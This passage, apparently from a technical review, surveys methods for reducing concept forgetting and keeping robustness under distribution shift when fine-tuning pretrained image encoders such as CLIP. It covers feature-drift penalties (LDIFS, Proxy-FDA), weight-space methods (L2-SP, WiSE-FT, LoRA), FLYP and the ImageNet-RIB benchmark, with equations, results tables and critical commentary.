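Both terms are zero only when $b_1 = 0.707$ and $v = 1.414$, which is the linear probe's solution, so training reaches the correct weights for any positive $\lambda$ if it runs long enough. With a small $\lambda$, $b_1$ first rises almost as far as it would without the penalty, then slowly falls back while the head grows. Stopping early would leave some of the distortion in place.

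The penalty also reproduces the probe's mistakes, because it holds features near their pretrained values whether or not those values are right. In the version of the example where the pretrained feature pointed the wrong way, anchored training would end with the probe's error of 1 rather than fine-tuning's 0.15.

### LDIFS

Mukhoti and colleagues call their penalty LDIFS, for $\ell_2$ distance in feature space. It compares the pretrained and fine-tuned encoders at five points spread through the network. At each point, the transformer they used has 50 vectors of 768 numbers, one for each of 49 image patches and one for the whole image. LDIFS joins each encoder's 50 vectors into one vector of 38,400 numbers and scales it to length 1. It then adds up the squared distances between the two encoders' vectors over the five points.

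After scaling, both vectors have length 1, so their squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. This distance depends only on direction and lies between 0 and 4, so doubling all the features at one point doesn't change the penalty. The experiments used $\lambda = 10$, so if the cosine at one point falls from 1 to 0.99, the loss rises by 0.2. The usual classification loss rises by about the same amount when the model gives the correct class a probability of 82% instead of 100%.

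LDIFS compares features at only five points in the network because using every layer would take too much memory. Even so, it compares 192,000 numbers per image. Storing them in advance for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take about 38 GB at four bytes per number, while storing a single vector of 768 features per image would take 0.15 GB.

Penalising only the last layer takes less computation, but it worked much less well when the researchers fine-tuned on EuroSAT, the satellite dataset. The distance over all five points stayed large, and the encoder forgot more. The researchers conclude that earlier layers also hold pretrained knowledge. Another explanation is that later layers can cancel a change in an earlier one for satellite images, leaving their last-layer features the same, but may not cancel it for other images, such as photographs of traffic signs.

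To set $\lambda$, Mukhoti and colleagues tried seven values from 0.01 to 100 and compared accuracy on held-out images from the task. A value of 10 generally did best, and they used it throughout. This procedure cannot detect forgetting, because the held-out images come from the same source as the training images. The researchers acknowledge that it may sometimes lead to a poor value.

### Measuring concept forgetting

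Concept forgetting is a fine-tuned encoder's loss of linear-probe accuracy on tasks it was not fine-tuned on. To measure it on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, one trains a new linear head on the fine-tuned encoder, trains another on the pretrained encoder, and subtracts their test accuracies:

$$\Delta_{\text{LP}}(\mathcal{D}) = A_{\text{LP}}(g_B, \mathcal{D}) - A_{\text{LP}}(g_{B_0}, \mathcal{D}).$$

A negative value means forgetting, and a frozen encoder always scores zero. Mukhoti and colleagues preferred new heads to CLIP's zero-shot heads because fine-tuning the image encoder can move its features out of alignment with the text encoder. A zero-shot head would then fail even if the features still separated the classes.

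They fine-tuned on ten tasks, and after each one measured the average change on the others. On the house-number task, which caused the most forgetting, ordinary fine-tuning reached 97.3% and lost an average of 11.1 points on the other tasks. LP-FT, whose better head was supposed to limit damage to the features, still lost 8.7. Starting from the same kind of head, LDIFS reached 96.95% and lost only 0.3.

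For eight of the ten fine-tuning tasks, LDIFS slightly improved the encoder's average performance on the other tasks, but this average can hide losses. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, average accuracy on eight other datasets rose by 1.18 points. Nearly all of the gain came from house numbers (+4.9) and traffic signs (+3.2), where the original CLIP features had been weak. Accuracy on car models fell by 1.3 points, so the frozen encoder would have been better for that task.

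LDIFS also reduced forgetting in other CLIP encoders and in DINOv2, but did not always eliminate it. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches of images, lost 5.1 points on average after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and 0.9 with LDIFS.

Keeping old training data also limits forgetting, but it protects only the tasks in that data. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on house numbers, then CIFAR-10, then aerial photographs. After the last task, accuracy on house numbers was 97.0% with retraining on all the data so far and 96.7% with LDIFS, which used only the current task's data. On six datasets outside the sequence, accuracy fell by an average of 4.7 points with retraining and rose by 0.1 with LDIFS.

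### Preserving neighbourhoods

Penalising squared distance discourages some changes that preserve the information in the features. The quarter turn in the earlier example moves every vector of length 1 by a squared distance of 2, but all pairwise cosines stay the same and a new linear head would do as well as before.

The old head fails once the features rotate. Suppose a zero-shot head has the vector $(1, 0)$ for hospitals and $(0, 1)$ for settlements, and a hospital has features $(0.8, 0.6)$. The head scores it 0.8 as a hospital and 0.6 as a settlement, so the prediction is correct. After a 90-degree rotation, the hospital's features are $(-0.6, 0.8)$, and the head predicts a settlement. A penalty that ignores rotation therefore suits settings where one can train new heads, but by itself it doesn't keep an existing head accurate.

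Huang and colleagues argue that matching each feature to its old value is too strong a constraint, and that a penalty should instead preserve which images lie near one another. They call this feature distribution alignment (FDA). For each image $i$ in a batch, the frozen encoder picks out the $K$ nearest other images, and the loss is

$$L_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\log\Big(1 + e^{\,w_{ij}\left(b - \cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau\right)}\Big).$$

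Here $n$ is the batch size, $z_i$ is the current feature vector of image $i$, and $\tau$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the cosine between the pretrained features of images $i$ and $j$ if $j$ is one of the $K$ neighbours, and minus that cosine if it is not. The loss uses no class labels, and when the pretrained cosines are positive, it falls as neighbours move together and as non-neighbours move apart.

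This loss depends on the current features only through their cosines, so rotating all of them together has no effect. Its minimum is not at the pretrained features, so it isn't strictly a distance from them. For example, with $\tau = 1$ and $b = 0$, the term for two neighbours with a pretrained cosine of 0.9 is 0.368 if nothing changes and 0.341 if they move to the same point. FDA therefore tightens the old neighbourhoods as well as preserving them.

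The choice of images in each batch matters more than it does for LDIFS, because an image's neighbours all come from its own batch. Huang and colleagues used batches of 64 images, four from each of 16 easily confused classes. Each image has only three others of its class in the batch, so with $K = 8$, at least five of its neighbours come from other classes. In one case, the neighbours were white dogs of two breeds. Colour doesn't identify either breed, but an encoder that still represents it may be more useful for another task.

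The full method, Proxy-FDA, adds synthetic features called proxies, which are meant to help when the task has few images. A network of 23,600 parameters, trained alongside the encoder, processes the features of an image's neighbours and forms proxies as weighted averages of the results. It does the same for the images that are not neighbours. One part of its loss keeps each proxy close to the set it came from, and another spreads the proxies out. Proxies bring the number of feature vectors in a batch of 64 images to about 90 and raise the added training time from 7% to 17%. They worked better than batches of 88 real images in a test with few training images per class, and better than averaging random pairs of features.

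The table shows results on the same ten tasks. For comparison, it includes L2SP, which penalizes changes to the encoder's weights instead of its features. The accuracies are from linear probes on the task used for fine-tuning.

| Method | Mean accuracy on the task (%) | Mean change on other tasks | Worst of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.90 | −4.37 | −11.12 |
| LP-FT | 91.55 | −2.59 | −8.73 |
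| L2SP | 90.69 | +0.29 | −2.11 |
| LDIFS | 91.66 | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| FDA | 91.86 | +1.39 | +0.67 |
| Proxy-FDA | 91.82 | +1.54 | +0.92 |

Proxy-FDA improved average accuracy on other tasks in all ten cases, with almost no loss of accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Most of its lead over LDIFS comes from the neighbourhood loss, and the proxies add only 0.15 points. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the first four rows match Mukhoti and colleagues' figures to two decimals, so Huang and colleagues probably copied them rather than rerunning the methods. The earlier runs used batches of 128 images without selecting confusable classes, which could account for part of the difference.

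Huang and colleagues tracked two distances between the original and fine-tuned features during training on EuroSAT. Proxy-FDA forgot less than LDIFS even though its squared distance was larger. Its optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD), which doesn't require each image to stay in its place, was smaller. If two images of the same kind swap positions, the squared distance rises but OTDD stays at zero. They conclude that OTDD is the better indicator of forgetting. This is plausible, but the plots cover only six methods on one fine-tuning task. The test also favours a flexible penalty, because concept forgetting is measured with a new head for every dataset, so rotating the features doesn't count as forgetting.

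### Less forgetting and accuracy under shift

Researchers measure forgetting by training a new head on the labels of a new task. Under distribution shift, the task stays the same, and the model has to use its old head on inputs unlike its training data. A model can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. If an encoder rotates all its features, it forgets nothing, because a new head can learn to use the rotated features, but a head that was trained before the rotation and kept fixed will no longer work. An encoder that forgets traffic signs may still recognise hospitals in satellite images of Africa.

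In the LDIFS experiments, Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet and then measured accuracy on separate tasks, including textures, satellite images and traffic signs. These experiments do not test accuracy on the same task under shift. Mukhoti and colleagues also report results on a version of ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings and cartoons, as do Huang and colleagues. Proxy-FDA scored 86.7% there and LDIFS 83.6%. But the models in that test trained on ImageNet-R itself, a few classes at a time, so the scores measure how well they learned classes in sequence, not how robust they are to an unfamiliar style.

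Huang and colleagues did test robustness to distribution shift in one experiment, using prompt tuning, which keeps CLIP's weights frozen and learns a few extra input vectors. After training on 16 ImageNet images per class, Proxy-FDA averaged 61.2% on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Two other methods that constrain training, OGEN and CLAP, averaged 60.6% and 60.0%. All three scored between 73.1% and 73.4% on ImageNet. The advantage is small, and it's unclear how much of it comes from the penalty, because the comparison doesn't include the same prompt-tuning method without Proxy-FDA. It also doesn't include LDIFS.

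In a related test, the researchers kept the text-built head but changed the classes, tuning prompts on half the classes in each of 11 datasets and testing on the other half. CoOp, a simple prompt-tuning method, scored 63.2% on the new classes, and adding Proxy-FDA raised this to 73.7%. The original CLIP model scored 74.2%, so the penalty removed most of the harm from tuning but did not improve on the original model. It did improve on the original when added to stronger methods, reaching 77.5% in the best case.

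### Penalties for unseen domains

Domain generalization research aims directly at accuracy under shift. A typical experiment on PACS trains a model on photographs, cartoons and sketches, then tests it on paintings of the same classes. In 2022, Cha and colleagues introduced MIRO, an anchoring method for this problem. They wanted the learned features to share as much information as possible with those of an oracle encoder, whose features work in every domain. No such encoder exists, so they used the pretrained one instead.

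The resulting penalty resembles a squared distance, but it has a learned variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each feature $j$. For current features $z$ and pretrained features $z^0$, it averages the following over images:

$$\sum_j \left[\log \sigma_j^2 + \frac{(z_j - z_j^0)^2}{\sigma_j^2}\right].$$

For a given amount of drift, the sum is smallest when each $\sigma_j^2$ equals the feature's mean squared drift, $D_j$, and it then becomes $\sum_j (\log D_j + 1)$. Halving any $D_j$ lowers this sum by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, whether $D_j$ was large or small. With an ordinary squared distance, halving a $D_j$ of 1 lowers the penalty a hundred times more than halving a $D_j$ of 0.01. MIRO's penalty therefore lets a few features move far from their pretrained values if the task needs it, while still discouraging drift in the rest.

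Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, anchor features to their pretrained values with a contrastive loss, which brings chosen pairs of feature vectors together and pushes others apart. In self-supervised pretraining, each pair usually comes from two altered versions of the same image. They found that adding this common form of the loss during fine-tuning lowered accuracy on new domains. In their example of how this can happen, an encoder trained on one domain separates its two classes perfectly and reaches the lowest possible contrastive loss. On a second domain it places each class where the other belongs, so its accuracy there is 0%.

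Their method, DCCL, alters the images more strongly and also pairs images of the same class from different domains, so a photograph and a sketch of a horse have to end up close together. This does nothing for domains missing from training. But when the researchers plotted PACS features, they noticed that the pretrained encoder already placed paintings in a loose but connected group with the training images of the same class, and that ordinary fine-tuning broke up these groups. DCCL therefore also pairs an image's current features with its pretrained ones, and an additional loss trains the model to retain what the pretrained features contain. The complete method outperformed earlier ones on five benchmarks. The plots are weaker evidence, because drawing hundreds of features in two dimensions can create or hide gaps.

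Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, question whether to preserve visual features at all. They estimated how much several encoders' features reveal about a PACS image's class and domain. Three image encoders, including CLIP's and DINOv2, revealed a good deal about both. Three text encoders, given generated captions of the same images, revealed the class but almost nothing about the domain. If an encoder's features record whether an image is a sketch, a penalty that preserves them also preserves that information, and a head can come to rely on it. However, the comparison depends on the captions, which included details of style but perhaps fewer than the images did.

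Their method replaces the pretrained image features with fixed text anchors. The anchor $t_k$ for class $k$ is that class's vector in CLIP's zero-shot head. The main loss trains the image encoder to give features $z$ that are closer to the right anchor than to the others:

$$L_{\text{sem}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z, t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{k'}\exp(\cos(z, t_{k'})/\tau)}.$$

Two further losses pull the features of each class's images together and align their average with the anchor. They come from the information bottleneck principle, which keeps the information in the features about the label and removes other information about the image. A sketch and a photograph of an apple have the same anchor, so matching it does not require the encoder to distinguish them.

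Lyou and colleagues support this by arguing that if an encoder can hold only a limited amount of information, anything it stores about style leaves less room for content. The argument is correct under its assumptions, but it matters in practice only if the encoder is close to its limit, which is hard to establish for a large network and a task with a few dozen classes. Lyou and colleagues also report that encoders trained with text guidance were less sensitive to small changes in images from new domains, and that the full method gave the best results on standard benchmarks.

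Proxy-FDA is designed to keep the information that two breeds of dog are both white, while the bottleneck in the text-anchored method is designed to remove it because colour doesn't determine breed. Each design suits the test used to evaluate it. Colour may help with a later task, so discarding it should increase concept forgetting. But if colour correlates with breed only in the training images, keeping it creates a risk that the model will rely on a spurious correlation. An encoder that serves many tasks may need a different penalty from one that does a single task in many places.

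### What a penalty on task inputs can guarantee

All of these penalties use the task's training images but are meant to preserve the encoder's behaviour on other images. This works for a linear encoder. Training never changes its features in directions perpendicular to the training data, with or without a squared-distance penalty. If the penalty reaches zero, the features also match their pretrained values in the remaining directions, so the whole encoder is identical to the pretrained one.

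No such guarantee exists for deep networks. For example, the one-feature encoders $g(x) = x$ and $g(x) = |x|$ agree on every positive input, so a penalty computed on positive inputs is zero for both, but they give opposite features for every negative input. Training may never turn one into the other, but the penalty would not prevent it. Tomihari and Sato's analysis implies that an update for one image in a deep network generally changes the features of others.

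A limited guarantee is possible if neither encoder is too sensitive to its input. Suppose that moving an input by a distance $r$ moves its features by at most $Kr$ in both encoders. If the features of a training image have drifted by $\delta$, those of any image at distance $r$ from it can have drifted by at most

$$\delta + 2Kr .$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $K = 1$, the limit is 0.5 for an image at distance $r = 0.2$. Feature vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the limit adds no constraint once $r$ reaches 0.95. It is useful mainly for images similar to those in the training set, which are the least likely to cause problems.

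The experimental evidence is more encouraging than the theory. When Mukhoti and colleagues applied LDIFS only to satellite images, the features of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic-sign images also stayed close to their pretrained values. They concluded that images from outside the task are unnecessary. But the loss on car models after training on CIFAR-10 shows that this protection is incomplete.

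The penalty needs no labels, so one could also compute it on unlabelled images from the places where the model will run. Huang and colleagues considered adding outside images but decided against it because it takes more computation and the images may not suit the task. One can also measure drift on such images after training. Large drift on the African images, for instance, would show that a penalty applied to American images had not held the features near their pretrained values on the African ones.

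## Limiting change in the weights

Unlike a penalty on feature drift, a restriction on the encoder's weights does not require a frozen copy of the encoder or depend on which images are used to compute it. The simplest restriction is a penalty on how far the weights move from their pretrained values.

### L2-SP

Weight decay, a standard part of neural network training, penalises the squared size of the weights and so pulls them towards zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, argued that zero is a poor reference point for a network that starts from useful weights. Their penalty, L2-SP (SP stands for "starting point"), pulls the encoder's weights $w$ towards their pretrained values $w^0$ and only the new head's weights $v$ towards zero:

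$$\Omega = \frac{\alpha}{2}\|w - w^0\|^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\|v\|^2 .$$

To see what the first term does, suppose the task loss is quadratic around its minimum $w^*$. One can then choose directions in weight space that don't interact, each with a curvature $c_i$ that measures how steeply the loss rises away from $w^*$. The penalised solution along each direction is

$$\tilde w_i = \frac{c_i}{c_i + \alpha}\,w^*_i + \frac{\alpha}{c_i + \alpha}\,w^0_i .$$

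With $\alpha = 1$, the weights move 90% of the way to $w^*$ in a direction with curvature 9, but only 9% of the way in a direction with curvature 0.1. The penalty therefore mainly restricts movement that would do little to reduce the task loss.

Li and colleagues pretrained ResNets on ImageNet or on Places 365, a collection of scene photographs, and fine-tuned them on smaller datasets. They then reattached the original head, without retraining it, to each fine-tuned encoder and measured how much accuracy the network had lost on its original task.

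| New task | Accuracy, weight decay (%) | Accuracy, L2-SP (%) | Change on original task, weight decay | Change on original task, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6 | 84.2 | −24.1 | −5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4 | 85.1 | −14.1 | −4.7 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | −15.4 | −4.2 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | −16.9 | −3.6 |

L2-SP improved accuracy on the new task and reduced forgetting. On the object dataset, it helped more when there were fewer training images. It also did better than freezing the early layers and training the rest with weight decay, no matter how many layers the researchers froze. These experiments did not test the new task under distribution shift.

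### Weight distance and feature distance

A small change in the weights can change the features a lot, and a large one can leave them the same. Take an encoder with two weights that computes $g(x) = w_2 w_1 x$, with $w_1 = 100$ and $w_2 = 0.01$, so that $g(x) = x$. Raising $w_2$ by 0.01 doubles every feature. Halving $w_1$ and doubling $w_2$ instead moves the weights by a distance of 50 but changes no feature. Large networks allow many changes that leave the features the same, such as swapping two hidden units along with their connections.

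The effect of a weight change also depends on the inputs. If a pixel is black in every training image, changing the weight on that pixel leaves the features of those images unchanged but alters the features of images where the pixel is not black. A feature penalty computed on the training images would not register this change, while L2-SP would penalise it. For a linear encoder, a change $\Delta B$ in the weights moves the features of any input $x$ by at most $\|\Delta B\|\,\|x\|$, whether or not $x$ resembles the training data. For a deep network, the corresponding bound includes a product of the layers' weight norms and is usually too loose to be useful.

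One remedy is to penalise changes to sensitive weights more heavily. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for learning tasks in sequence, multiplies each squared change by an estimate of how strongly that weight affects the predictions on the original task. In the example, the squared sensitivity of $g$ is 10,000 for $w_2$ and 0.0001 for $w_1$ if the inputs have a mean square of 1. Doubling the feature by changing $w_2$ then incurs a penalty of 1. The pair of changes that cancel each other incurs a larger penalty of 1.25, because EWC penalises each weight separately and doesn't account for the cancellation. When Li and colleagues added these sensitivities to L2-SP, accuracy on the new tasks was about the same, and the drop in accuracy on the original tasks shrank by only about half a point.

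### WiSE-FT

Instead of restricting training, one can fine-tune freely and then move the weights part of the way back. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, averaged the weights of a zero-shot CLIP model, $\theta_0$, with those of the same model after fine-tuning, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

They called this method WiSE-FT, for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning". It produces a single network, so predictions take no more computation than before, and trying another value of $\alpha$ requires no further training. The table shows their results with a large CLIP vision transformer. The shifted score is the average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

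| Model | ImageNet (%) | Shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Trained head, frozen encoder | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT on the head only, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 83.7 | 75.9 |
| WiSE-FT on all weights, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Averaging all the weights improved on both original models, on ImageNet and under shift. Radford and colleagues had found that a head trained on frozen CLIP features loses robustness, so averaging only the head is useful too. For a linear head, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two heads' scores, so when the heads disagree, the more confident one determines the prediction. The zero-shot head tended to be more confident on shifted images, and the trained head on ImageNet. If the zero-shot head scores the right class 3 points above a wrong one, and the trained head scores that wrong class 1 point above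 the right one, the average still puts the right class ahead by 1 point.

This argument does not extend to the encoder, whose output is not linear in its weights. In the two-weight example, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both compute $g(x) = x$, but their average, $(0, 0)$, gives zero for every input. Networks trained from different random starting points have this problem, and averaging them typically does no better than guessing. Averaging works when accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Wortsman and colleagues found that on ImageNet and all five shifts, for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

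$$\mathrm{Acc}\big((1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta_1\big) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_1).$$

Starting fine-tuning at $\theta_0$ makes this more likely, but there's no proof that it will hold. The method also needs a pretrained model that can already attempt the task, as CLIP can with a head made from text.

ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how aggressively to fine-tune. Two learning rates gave ImageNet scores within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. Wortsman and colleagues also tried an L2-SP-style penalty on distance from the zero-shot weights, but no setting matched WiSE-FT's best results. If training finds the minimum of the penalised loss, no other model at the same distance from $\theta_0$ can have a lower task loss. WiSE-FT's weight averaging still did better, which suggests that distance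 in weight space is not a good measure of the damage fine-tuning does.

### Freezing some of the layers

Linear probing freezes everything except the last layer. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, instead trained one block of a network at a time and froze the rest. They adapted a model trained on a large source dataset, using a small labelled sample of the shifted data, such as 1,000 corrupted images. They aimed to repair a model after a known shift, whereas L2-SP and WiSE-FT use no data from the shifted distribution.

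They used seven tasks with three types of shift, and in every task the best single block did better than full fine-tuning.

| What changes | Tasks | Best part to train |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Corrupted CIFAR-10, corrupted ImageNet | First block |
| The subtypes within each class | Living-17, Entity-30 | A middle block |
| The relation between features and labels | CIFAR-10 with reversed labels, Waterbirds, CelebA | Last layer |

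Which layers need to change depends on what the shift alters. Noise changes the pixels but not the underlying image, so the first block can learn to compensate while the rest of the network stays fixed. In the reversed CIFAR-10 task, class 0 becomes class 9, class 1 becomes class 8 and so on. Reordering the head's weight vectors solves this completely, so the encoder doesn't need to change. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the source data contain a spurious correlation, which the adaptation set removes by balancing the groups.

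Lee and colleagues also tested a CLIP vision transformer on two natural shifts from WILDS.

| Part trained | Camelyon17, tumour slides (%) | FMoW, satellite images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Embedding layer | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

Training the embedding layer, which processes the raw image patches, worked best for shifts between hospitals, whose slides differ mainly in how they look. Later blocks worked best for shifts between regions, where the shape and spacing of buildings differ. However, the gaps were smaller with a different optimiser, AdamW, and finding the best block requires labelled target data. Choosing layers automatically by the size of their gradients could beat full fine-tuning but not the best manual choice.

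Updating the wrong layers can greatly reduce accuracy when there are no labels. In one experiment, a model adapted to a stream of corrupted ImageNet images by making its own predictions more confident and consistent. Updating all the layers reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

### Low-rank adapters

In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the trainable correction to a frozen weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the adapted layer uses

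$$W = W_0 + \frac{a}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $a$ is a fixed scale. With $m = n = 768$ and $r = 8$, the correction has 12,288 parameters, about 2% of the 589,824 in $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model.

The correction $BAx$ depends on at most $r$ directions in the layer's input, because it is zero whenever $Ax = 0$. The rank doesn't limit its size along those directions, so a low-rank change can still be large.

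*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning of language models on programming and mathematics. In the usual low-rank settings, LoRA learned the new material substantially less well but kept more of the model's performance on other tasks. It also forgot less than models trained with weight decay or dropout, two common ways to limit overfitting. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow. These results leave open whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less.

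In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa on six text classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equivalent accuracy, then measured how well each model still predicted missing words in its pretraining text. Full fine-tuning caused more forgetting on all six tasks, so learning less cannot fully explain why LoRA causes less forgetting. But with some choices of learning rate and scale, LoRA reached nearly the same task accuracy and caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

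"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" traced LoRA's forgetting to "intruder dimensions." Any weight matrix can be broken down into directions, called singular vectors, each with a strength. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest existing directions, while LoRA added strong new ones, the intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the originals. Weakening them after training restored much of the models' ability on the pretraining text with little loss on the task. Intruder dimensions also accumulated when a model learned several tasks in sequence, and LoRA then tended to forget more.

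*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to learning rate than full fine-tuning is, so the learning rate needs particular care with LoRA.

### FLYP

Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, left the weights free and changed the loss instead. Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP replaces the image–text matching loss with a classification loss. Their method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", and continues with the original loss. For a batch of images and captions, with $s_{ij}$ the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, this is

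$$L = -\sum_i \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} - \sum_i \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}} .$$

The first term matches each image to its caption, and the second matches each caption to its image. Training updates both encoders, and the final model classifies images with a head made from the updated text encoder.

Goyal and colleagues compared FLYP with several other methods on one CLIP encoder and chose all settings using ID data. The averaged columns show results after applying WiSE-FT to each fine-tuned model, with the $\alpha$ that gave the best ID validation accuracy.

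| Method | ImageNet (%) | Shifted (%) | ImageNet, averaged (%) | Shifted, averaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | – | – |
| Linear probing | 79.9 | 57.2 | 80.0 | 58.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 82.5 | 61.3 |
| L2-SP | 81.6 | 57.9 | 82.2 | 58.9 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 82.1 | 61.8 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 82.9 | 63.2 |

Averaging improved full fine-tuning by 6.5 points under shift, more than L2-SP gained by restricting training. FLYP and LP-FT were about equal under shift before averaging, but FLYP was better after it. The differences were smaller on WILDS. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 39.2% for full fine-tuning, 39.4% for L2-SP, 40.4% for LP-FT and 41.3% for FLYP, with margins of error of up to one point. Averaging did not help the other methods on this dataset, although Wortsman and colleagues gained 3.5 points on it with a larger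 encoder and $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5. Choosing $\alpha$ on ID validation data may give a value too close to 1, since the data contain no shifted images.

FLYP may preserve features because pretraining has already adapted both encoders to its loss, so the features may need to change less for the new task. The text encoder can also adapt to the image features, which reduces how much the image encoder has to change. In support of this, freezing the text encoder lowered scores on the camera-trap dataset by 2.5 points ID and 1.3 points OOD. The loss itself also matters, since updating both encoders with a classification loss did worse than FLYP.

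When two images in a batch have the same class, FLYP's loss pushes each away from the other's caption, although that caption is correct for both. Correcting this apparent flaw by removing the terms responsible lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a tumour dataset with two classes. Goyal and colleagues concluded that matching pretraining exactly is important, but they call the reason an open question. They measured accuracy but did not test whether FLYP's features drift less.

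### ImageNet-RIB

In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared most of these methods across encoders with different pretraining. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. They fine-tuned a model on one version, measured the average change in accuracy on the other seven, and repeated this for each version. The table gives the mean change in percentage points for base-size vision transformers.

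The first three encoders were pretrained on ImageNet, a larger labelled set of 14 million images, and LAION-2B (two billion image–text pairs), respectively. All three had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet. The encoders in the last two columns went straight from image–text pretraining to the benchmark, with heads made from text. A model soup averages the weights of several models, here the pretrained one and three fine-tuned ones.

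| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-21K | LAION-2B | LAION-2B, text head | SigLIP 2, text head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 | −37.4 | −25.7 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | – | – |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 | – | – |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −52.5 | −20.7 |
| EWC | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.5 | −13.1 | −3.1 |
| FLYP | – | – | – | −36.6 | −28.7 |
| WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.5$ | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 | −23.2 | −7.3 |
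| Model soup | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 | −18.9 | −4.2 |

Encoders pretrained on more diverse data lost more, and those pretrained on image–text pairs lost by far the most. Of the three encoders already fine-tuned on ImageNet, the LAION-2B one began with the highest accuracy under shift, but full fine-tuning left it below the encoder pretrained only on ImageNet. Losses also grew with the amount of pretraining data among CLIP models of one design. Those pretrained on 100 million, 400 million and two billion pairs lost 7.3, 23.8 and 33.0 points, respectively. Kumar and colleagues had predicted that the gap between probing and fine-tuning would widen as features improved, and it does in the first three columns.

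Much of the loss came from the training recipe, however. Hwang and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, a common choice for ImageNet classifiers. When they switched to AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001, the usual choice for CLIP, the LAION-2B encoder's loss under full fine-tuning fell from 38.1 points to 4.8, and it still fitted the training images. The two image–text encoders remained the worst of the four that had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. But with text heads, three CLIP encoders lost only 0.9 to 2.6 points, similar to the 2.2 lost by one of the encoders pretrained on ImageNet labels. The finding that broader pretraining leads to larger losses is therefore much weaker with AdamW and the lower learning rate.

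The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. A LAION-2B encoder lost more accuracy when Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned it on smaller subsets of ImageNet, and the benchmark's training sets are much smaller than ImageNet's. This difference in size helps explain why full fine-tuning lowered accuracy under shift by only 3.9 points in Goyal and colleagues' ImageNet experiment.

On SigLIP 2, the most recent encoder in the comparison, EWC and weight averaging still lost much less than full fine-tuning, but FLYP lost more. LoRA's results varied most: it protected one LAION-2B encoder and did worse than full fine-tuning on the other, which fits its sensitivity to training settings. But Hwang and colleagues tested AdamW only with full fine-tuning, so this ranking may change under the gentler recipe. The scores also don't measure how well each method learned its new dataset. LoRA learned little, and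 averaging gained less accuracy than full fine-tuning.

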